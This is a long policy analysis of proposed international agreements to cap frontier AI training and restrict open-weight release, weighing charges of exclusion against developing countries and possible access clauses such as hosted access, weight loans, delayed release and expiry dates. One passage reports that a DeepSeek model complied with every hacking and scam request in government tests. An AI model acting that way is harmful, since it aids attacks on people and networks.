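
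In return, Article IV of the NPT recognizes an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It also commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, with attention to the needs of developing countries. Article VI commits them to negotiate on disarmament, which many non-nuclear states say the five nuclear-weapon states have failed to do in good faith.

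India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1998, after India tested nuclear weapons, the government adviser Jaswant Singh published *Against Nuclear Apartheid* in Foreign Affairs, an essay objecting to a permanent division between states allowed to have these weapons and all others. Critics of wider export controls use the related phrase "technological apartheid" for rules that let a few countries decide which technology the rest can have.

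India also faced such controls in computing. In the 1980s, the United States refused to sell it one of the most powerful Cray supercomputers, partly for fear that it would help weapons research, and sold it a weaker one for weather forecasting. India set up a supercomputer program in 1988 and had a working machine three years later. The refusal delayed India, but it caused lasting resentment and gave the country a reason to build its own supercomputers.

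Countries that exported nuclear technology had grounds for caution, because India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. After the test, exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened their rules. Developing countries complained that this broke the promise in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

An AI agreement modeled on the NPT could draw similar complaints, and the MIRI draft offers less in return. Its preamble mentions "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, but none of its articles makes that access a right like the one in the NPT's Article IV.

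The comparison fails in other respects. A reactor costs billions of dollars, and its supplier has to hand over scarce equipment and fuel. A developer can give its weights to every country at almost no cost, so a refusal is harder to excuse. However, inspectors can measure a reactor's fuel to check that nobody has diverted it to a bomb. They have no similar way to check how people use a downloaded model, which may help some users write medical software and others attack a hospital.

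The NPT also required most of its members to forgo weapons they had never had. Companies, universities and governments around the world already use open-weight models and expect better ones every few months. An agreement would end a supply they have built on, which is politically harder than asking them to forgo something new.

### What governments say

In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries. China proposed it, more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. It calls for help with skills and infrastructure and for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. The resolution is not binding and gives no country a right to anyone's model, but a government that signed an exclusive AI agreement would have to explain how the agreement was consistent with the resolution.

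China has gone further in presenting itself as the champion of open access. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-source communities and offers developing countries help with infrastructure and training. When announcing the plan, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. A year later, President Xi Jinping promised to promote Chinese open-source models and train thousands of AI practitioners across the developing world (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*).

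China also offers advantages to members of its World AI Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. In October 2026, a commerce ministry spokesperson promised them easier technology exports for capacity-building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. The spokesperson did not explain what "easier" would mean or which technologies would qualify. Like the MIRI draft, this arrangement gives benefits to members, but the consequences of staying outside are much milder.

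Chinese officials have been considering limits of their own. In reported talks with leading developers, the options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect China to release basic models freely, review frontier models for security and keep the most sensitive ones within China.

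India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for open-source AI systems at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said that governance must also mean access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. In July 2025, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries. At an April 2025 meeting in Kigali, African governments set out plans for a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent.

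None of these governments appears to have taken a public position on the four drafts. In their statements, they ask for computing power and money at least as much as for model weights, so keeping open release legal would meet only part of their demands.

They also worry about different dangers than the drafters do. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that debates about AI in many emerging economies are mostly about dependence, market concentration and subordination to larger powers. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and rogue AI often seem remote. After the United States cut off Anthropic's models, people abroad worried mainly that Washington had a "kill switch". The order responded to a possible security flaw, but it did more to persuade other countries that they needed their own AI than that AI was dangerous.

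American policy on open models has been inconsistent. *Geopolitical Considerations* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's NTIA, said that open American weights could deepen relations with developing countries and reduce their use of rival states' models, but warned that those rivals could put the weights to military use. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for exporting the full American technology stack, from chips to applications. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (June 2026) listed erratic controls on access to advanced models among the obstacles to that plan.

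### National models built on open weights

Governments outside the United States and China have started many AI projects. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. The ten countries that joined the list in the first half of 2026 are all lower- or middle-income, including Ghana, Nepal, Pakistan and Paraguay. Most of the recent projects provide data centers or computing power, but many of the others develop models.

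Few governments try to build a competitive model from scratch. Most model projects that disclose their starting point adapt a foreign open-weight model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by one of the index's co-authors, counts 36 uses of an existing model across 23 projects in an earlier version of the data, current to January 2026. Meta's Llama accounted for 14 of these uses, models from the French company Mistral for 7, Google's Gemma for 6 and Alibaba's Qwen for 5.

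The world depends less on Chinese open models than is widely thought. Chinese models lead in downloads, but as of mid-2026 about three-fifths of the foreign models that governments had built on were American. Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Greece and Chile have used Llama, an American model family, for national or regional models. Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have used models from the French company Mistral, and the United Arab Emirates built K2-Think, one of its flagship models, on China's Qwen.

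Governments that adapt open models usually publish the result. Of the 50 national language model projects in the January data, 43 had released their weights in some form or announced that they would. Miotti and Wasil's ban on transferring large models could therefore affect governments as publishers too. For example, it would stop Switzerland from sharing Apertus, which is well above the limit.

These developers often have modest needs. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes Sunflower, a multilingual Ugandan model built on Alibaba's Qwen 3. Its developer switched to Google's Gemma for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train, need less computing power to run, fit on phones, and handle speech, which helps people who cannot read well.

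A training cap would still allow models like these. Training a model with 4 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes about 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the MIRI limit. Google could keep making such models with the inspectors' approval, and existing larger models would remain available. The cap would do the most harm where a country needs the best available model, for instance to find flaws in its own software before attackers do.

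About 40 percent of the national model projects that CNAS tracks now train models from scratch, the highest share so far, because governments worry that foreign providers may cut them off. All of these models are far behind the frontier, but some are useful. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did better than one of Meta's models.

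Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen two days after the American order against Anthropic, according to Lawfare. The city must have started work well before the order, so the timing shows only that the city already wanted a model it could keep.

### If companies stopped publishing

The charge of exclusion assumes that, without an agreement, developers would keep publishing their best models, but nobody has promised this. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted that China's most powerful models would probably not stay freely downloadable. Two weeks later, China published its draft export rules, which CNAS described as a potential shift in the country's longtime support for open weights. Companies are also becoming more cautious. Meta decided that its Muse Spark model was not suitable for open release in its current form, and the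 CNAS co-author sees signs that Alibaba is moving toward closed models too.

The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) warns that a Chinese withdrawal from open AI could devastate start-ups and research institutions abroad that have turned to Chinese models as an alternative to Silicon Valley. National projects would be less exposed, since most that build on foreign models use American or French ones.

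A Chinese withdrawal would initially set users of open models back about three months, the current gap between the best Chinese and American open-weight models. The setback could grow if American companies then felt less pressure to publish. An international ban on release would be much worse for these users because it would cut off American, Chinese and European sources at once, leaving no alternative.

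### The industry letter

Technology companies made their own case for open weights in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated July 24, 2026, and published by Microsoft. It had 32 signatories at first, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), and more than 200 others signed later. The signatories include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

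The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They say open models increase competition and keep customers from being locked in to one provider. They ask the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend ordinary distillation and want targeted laws against its unlawful use.

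On safety, the signatories admit that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models and help fix them. The point about defenders is reasonable. The comparison with open-source software, where many people can find and repair a mistake, is weaker, because nobody has to install a safer version of a model when the developer publishes one, and a criminal would have good reason to keep the old one.

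Many of the signatories would profit from open release. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who wants to run a model. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave rent out computing power. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that would otherwise have to pay closed developers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* says that Meta publishes some models to undercut closed competitors while keeping its most advanced systems private. OpenAI and Google also sell closed flagship models, so supporting open weights in general commits them to little.

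The same interests appear in other arguments for openness. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) compares closed models to renting and open ones to owning, and urges countries to invest in their own open-weight capabilities. Its author works for Reflection, an AI developer that signed the letter. The comparison could still be right, and many governments with no commercial stake have reached similar conclusions.

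The letter is weak evidence about exclusion mainly because it is addressed to Americans. It promises them greater control over the technology they use and objects, among other things, that restrictions could drive innovation overseas. The Kenyan or Brazilian government might welcome that shift. The signatories' argument for keeping the United States ahead supports open release only as long as open release helps keep it ahead.

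### Replies to the charge

Whether an agreement excludes other countries depends heavily on what its leading members give up. The charge would be largely correct if the United States and China banned open release but kept training, because their companies could go on improving closed models and selling access while everyone else lost the free alternative.

A training cap would bind the countries that lead in AI, whereas the NPT let the five recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese companies would have to stop the large training runs that keep them ahead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the plan's drawbacks. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, by CFG's figures, and the European Union 5 to 6 percent, so American companies would give up the most planned training.

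A cap could even help countries that are behind. The Stanford memo describes a possible future in which a few leading companies pull far ahead of open models and the United States gains unprecedented leverage over everyone else. A country that expected this future might prefer a cap that would keep the gap at its present size.

The cap would preserve an existing inequality, because the leading companies would keep closed models that no one else could legally reproduce. A rule against publishing those models would prevent some misuse, but it would also write the inequality into law. Safety and equal access conflict here, and no choice of threshold removes the conflict, though guaranteed hosted access or an expiry date on the restrictions might reduce it.

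The harms the drafters fear would also fall on poorer countries, often more heavily. Kimi K3 can attack weakly defended networks once it has access, and countries with few security specialists have many such networks. In 2022, before such models existed, a criminal gang disrupted Costa Rica's tax and customs systems so badly that the president declared a national emergency. CNAS reports that in American government tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

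A biological attack could be worse. At the end of 2021, a year after Covid-19 vaccination began, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. These countries would probably also wait longest for protection from an engineered disease. If the drafters are right that ASI could kill everyone, preventing it would benefit every country, including those that had no part in writing the agreement.

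Relying on Chinese open models also creates dependence. CFG warns Europe that adopting them uncritically "substitutes one dependency for another". Sharma agrees that a country can keep downloaded weights forever, but argues that it still depends on the supplier for the next release and for the chips, cloud services and training around the model. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to attract customers to its cloud business, and Moonshot requires large companies that host K3 to negotiate a separate agreement.

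Sharma compares this to China's earlier sales of telephone networks. In 2006, the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state-backed credit to build a national network, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split its next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. Sharma thinks dependence on Chinese AI is still shallow, because a ministry can retrain its system on an American model within months.

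Sunflower's developer switched from Qwen to Gemma, which supports this. A country can manage its dependence on any one developer as long as others keep publishing, so the risk of relying on China is a good reason to have more suppliers rather than to adopt an agreement that would remove them all.

The shared danger is a better argument for restrictions, but it doesn't justify leaving the decisions to two governments. If poorer countries would suffer at least as much from a dangerous model as the United States or China, they have an equally strong claim to help decide which models are too dangerous to release. The elected seats in the book's treaty partly meet this claim. Under the MIRI draft, other countries would accept the restrictions first, and their place on the council would be left to later bargaining.

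## Access clauses offered in return

If states that lose access to new open-weight models ask for something in return, negotiators could offer guaranteed hosted access, loans of weights to vetted institutions, publication after a fixed delay, exemptions for narrow models, shared computing, or an end date for the restrictions. Each of these would bring back some of the risk that led governments to restrict release.

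The four main drafts offer little access in return for the restrictions. Scholefield and colleagues suggest sharing AI resources as an incentive to join, and the MIRI draft has rules on chips and narrow models. The policy paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international agency that would both inspect AI development and spread the benefits of AI. Another, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), examines how a cap on training should end.

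| Clause | What the excluded state receives | Who can take it back | Risk that returns | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed hosted access | Use of a leading closed model | The owner or its government | Distillation, and misuse by customers who are hard to bar | Stanford FSI; none of the four drafts |
| Loan of weights | A private copy it can adapt | The lender, but only on paper | Leaks and theft | Belfield, for allies |
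| Delayed release | A permanent copy of an older model | Nobody, once the weights are out | Misuse of whatever the model can do | None of the four drafts |
| Narrow exemption | Permission to train specialized models | The United States or China, by veto | Specialized models with dangerous uses | Scher and colleagues |
| Shared computing | Chips, or time on them | The data center's owner or the Executive Council | Secret training | Belfield; Scher and colleagues |
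| Expiry date | Freedom to train and publish later | States that can extend the agreement | All of the original risks at once | Finke |

### Guaranteed hosted access

The Stanford FSI memo discusses "assured access", in which the United States would promise other countries access to frontier models in return for safety and security commitments. This could appeal to a country that does most of its work with open models but needs a frontier model for a few difficult jobs, such as finding flaws in the software that runs its power grid.

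The MIRI draft does not promise parties access to AI models. Under its article on testing, they get access to models they did not train only if the owner grants it. The commentary adds that parties could also ban non-parties from using models over the internet.

A useful guarantee of access would have to specify the model, the price, the amount of use and the permitted purposes. Otherwise a supplier could keep its promise while offering an outdated model or charging more than most ministries can afford. Even a generous guarantee would not suit every task, because requests pass through the model owner's servers and few governments would send military plans or tax records to a foreign company.

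The guarantee also conflicts with the owner's power to bar a customer or withdraw a dangerous model. Limiting that power makes the service more dependable but harder to control. A customer who is hard to bar could also distill the model more easily.

A rule of equal treatment could ease this conflict. The supplier's government could withdraw a dangerous model only by withdrawing it from everyone, including its own citizens. It could bar individual users for proven misuse, but not whole countries. Under this rule, the US government could still have acted on a security flaw in June 2026, but it could not have limited its order to foreigners.

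### Whether the guarantee would hold

A contract with an AI company offers limited protection because the company must obey its own government, as the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed. Compensation would not restore the service. A treaty could also bind the government, but under American law a later act of Congress can override it within the United States.

Nuclear history gives two reasons for caution. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and Belfield notes that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. In 1963, the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear power plant for 30 years. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, and the American deliveries stopped.

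France took over the fuel supply for India's Tarapur nuclear plant in the early 1980s, with Washington's agreement, and kept the plant running. A country that wanted a second AI supplier would need one under a different government, because a single American order could cut off both Anthropic and OpenAI. Contracts with one American and one Chinese company would protect the country if either government acted alone. But under the MIRI draft, the two governments would run the agreement together and could jointly cut off a non-party.

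Stanford FSI reports that many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that without trust, assurances matter less than mutual leverage. India could offer data and Brazil energy, but many countries have nothing comparable. A country may be able to use its leverage only once, because suppliers would then look elsewhere. Smaller countries could improve their position by buying access as a group.

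Hosting models internationally would make it harder for a supplier to cut off access. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan since 2019. A member that meets the inspection rules can buy from it if politics interrupts its usual supply. A similar body for AI could keep a copy of a leading model in a neutral country and serve customers whom the original supplier had cut off.

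The host country could still seize the data center. Scher and colleagues in fact suggest moving important AI infrastructure to third countries so that others could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew from the agreement. The copy of the weights stored there would also give thieves another target. Unlike reactor fuel, it would lose much of its value if training continued elsewhere and the supplier stopped sending updates. International hosting would therefore work best alongside a training cap, which would keep the stored model close to the frontier. Hosting is probably the most dependable of the three arrangements, but the supplier's government would have to give up sole control of the weights.

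### Lending weights

Belfield comes closest to proposing a loan. Under Belfield's plan for an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies, members could use a model through a central service, or the partnership could transfer the model to a licensed organization in each participating state. The plan is for allies that help pay for the project, so an agreement would have to extend it to poorer countries.

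A national laboratory or university with borrowed model weights could adapt the model to local languages, keep its data private and continue working if a foreign service shut down. The lender could demand the weights back but could not confirm that the borrower had deleted every copy. The United States has spent decades retrieving highly enriched uranium it supplied to research reactors abroad, even though inspectors can weigh the returned material.

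Hardware could make a loan easier to end. Scher and colleagues describe a safeguard against withdrawal from the agreement, in which chips would stop working unless several countries kept renewing the chips' licenses. A lender could require borrowers to use such chips, though a stolen copy would still run on other chips.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of borrowers. Suppose each one has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights in any year, independently of the others. With ten borrowers, the chance of at least one leak in five years is about 40 percent. With 50 borrowers, it is 92 percent:

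1 − 0.99^(50 × 5) ≈ 0.92

Nobody knows the true rate, and good security might make it much lower. But one leak is enough to make a model public, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Lending is therefore best suited to a few well-protected institutions, so most universities and companies in the excluded countries would not get a copy.

### Release after a fixed delay

Another clause could let developers sell hosted access to a new model immediately but require them to publish its weights after, say, 12 months. None of the four drafts proposes this. Özcan and colleagues would make release depend on evidence of safety, whenever that becomes available. A fixed date is easier to check, and nobody could take the model back once its weights were published.

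How much the excluded state loses by waiting depends on how fast AI improves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software work, double about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend holds, a 12-month delay covers 3.3 doublings:

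2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

A model released 12 months late would therefore handle tasks about one tenth as long as frontier models can, or 2.7-hour tasks when frontier models can handle 27-hour tasks.

| Delay | Frontier's lead in task length | Delayed model's time horizon when the frontier is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 2.7 hours |
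| 24 months | 100 times | 16 minutes |

If open-weight models' current lag of about three months also holds for long software tasks, a 12-month delay would reduce the length of tasks that downloadable models can complete from about 15 hours to 2.7 hours. Countries that rely on open models would probably see this as a large loss, even though the clause promised them every model eventually.

The tenfold ratio is more reliable than the number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. That would put the ratio between about 8 and 13. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 2.7 hours could be anything from 1.2 to 6.2 hours.

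A tenfold difference in task length also doesn't always mean the same difference in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily each time task length doubles, so the gap between 2.7 hours and 27 hours is probably substantial.

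But a model can be far behind the frontier and still be dangerous. The gap matters to a company whose competitors use the newest model, but an attacker only needs a model good enough for the attack. Work that takes a skilled person 2.7 hours could include breaking into a poorly protected network. The attacker can also divide a longer job into parts or try again after a failure. If each attempt independently had a 50 percent chance of success, five attempts would have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. The real figure would be lower, because a model often fails repeatedly at the same task for the same reason.

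The danger would also grow while the delay stayed the same. A year from now, on METR's trend, frontier models would be able to do tasks about 270 hours long, and the clause would make today's 27-hour models public. A year later, it would make the 270-hour models public. The models anyone could download would stay a factor of ten behind the frontier, but the tasks they could do would become ten times longer every year. Defenders would have 12 months to use the better models before they became public.

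Under a training cap, however, the frontier would largely stop advancing, so the same clause would give the public the leading models after 12 months and eliminate the gap. The clause would also defeat a rule against publishing existing closed models.

A fixed delay is therefore safer if each model is tested before release. However, the leading states could use the test to postpone releases indefinitely. To prevent this, an independent body could run the test, and the release could go ahead unless the body found a specific danger. Developers could also publish without waiting any model no stronger than the best open one, similar to the exemption in the American rule of January 2025. This would add little risk, but excluded states would gain little they didn't already have.

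### Narrow models and shared computing

Under the MIRI draft, a technical body could let specialized models, such as medical ones, exceed the training cap. It could also treat smaller runs that would normally need approval as approved by default. The body's director would decide which activities were safe, but the United States or China could veto the decision. An excluded state would receive permission to train a model but would still need the data, staff and chips.

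Narrow models can be unsafe. The largest version of ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, slightly above the MIRI cap. EvolutionaryScale, which developed ESM3, published only a much smaller version, after removing data on viruses and other hazards from the training set. Belfield expects safety institutes to test such biological design tools as well as general models. An exemption should therefore depend on what a model could be used for, and inspectors would need to check that a project labeled as medical was not training a general model.

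Shared computing would help countries use the models they already have. Belfield would give the proposed agency a "dual mandate" like the IAEA's, to promote the technology while preventing its misuse. The agency could, for example, train people and build computing capacity. Belfield also cites a French proposal for a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to fund computing in developing countries.

Running one large model is fairly inexpensive. At 2025 prices, the 70 H100 chips needed for Kimi K3 would cost about $2.2 million, plus the building and electricity. But those chips could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about five and a half months, so the MIRI draft would put them under monitoring. The draft's verification methods could include remote controls that let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance.

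The commentary on the MIRI draft describes a less drastic safeguard, which is to connect chips with slow cables. Training usually needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a country could still run an existing model for its hospitals and schools but could not train a large one.

Parties to the MIRI agreement could normally buy AI chips from one another, but the council could limit annual world production. The limit would allow for replacement and "modest expansion". If existing owners received most of the new chips, countries that had few when the agreement began would stay behind. Guaranteeing these countries a fixed share of new chips would address this better than a general right to buy.

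### Expiry dates

Finke recommends a five-year agreement among NATO members and China. During that time, a new organization would draw up conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it.

An expiry date is easy to verify, but it may arrive before AI is safe to develop. Finke also points out that developers who expected the limits to end could spend the last years preparing for larger training runs. They would know when to lobby governments against renewal.

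How much an excluded state gains from an expiry date depends on how well the release limits work. If capability spreads anyway, through leaks, distillation or developers outside the agreement, the state will already have most of what it would get when the limits expire. If the limits work, their expiry becomes the state's main route to the technology, but the leading states then have more to gain from postponing the date, because their companies can sell access to models that nobody else can copy.

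This problem would be worst under an agreement that restricted release but let training continue. After two years at METR's rate, frontier models would handle tasks about a hundred times as long as the last public models could. Ending the limits would cost the leading companies more each year. Their governments would also have a stronger safety argument for delay, since the unreleased models would be more dangerous, and an excluded state would find it hard to tell whether the safety concern was sincere. A training cap would reduce the incentive to delay because the lead would stop growing, though companies would still profit from the closed models they already had.

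Time limits in earlier treaties between unequal states have had different outcomes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, although the nuclear powers had not disarmed. Japan, which had accepted a smaller fleet than the United States and Britain under the Washington Naval Treaty, gave notice in 1934 and was free of the treaty two years later.

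The restrictions should end automatically on a set date unless the excluded states vote to extend them, so that the date gives those states some bargaining power. An agreement could also require a concession for every extension, such as more shared computing or a shorter delay before models become public.

### MIRI's conditions for lifting restrictions

The MIRI draft has no expiry date and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard it will be to align a superintelligence. They would wait for conditions such as these:

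- alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years
- experts agree that methods for aligning ASI work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation are in place
- a globally monitored project is developing AI with due caution

World leaders could add others, such as a plan for mass unemployment.

Conditions for lifting the restrictions would track the danger more closely than a fixed end date. But the agreement's article on duration doesn't list any conditions, and meeting them would not lift the restrictions automatically. The Executive Council would have to agree by consensus, so the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place alone. Other parties could recommend changes at a review conference every three years, but the council could ignore them. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters,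 so withdrawing would not give it the technology either.

The conditions leave room for disagreement. Finke suggests that a council of experts could judge progress, but notes that governments might weigh the risks differently from the experts. If the conditions required a particular country to join the global project, that country could also keep the agreement in force by refusing. The United States and China would be most likely to have that power.

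The condition on proliferation matters most to countries that depend on open weights. If training can resume only after strong controls on the spread of AI are in place, those controls would probably continue afterwards. The leading developers could then start building larger models again while everyone else still needed permission to download them.

An agreement could keep the cap on the largest training runs until MIRI's safety conditions were met, but let limits on releasing less dangerous models expire after five years unless the excluded states agreed to renew them. This would give those states a date they could rely on without requiring anyone to publish the most dangerous models.
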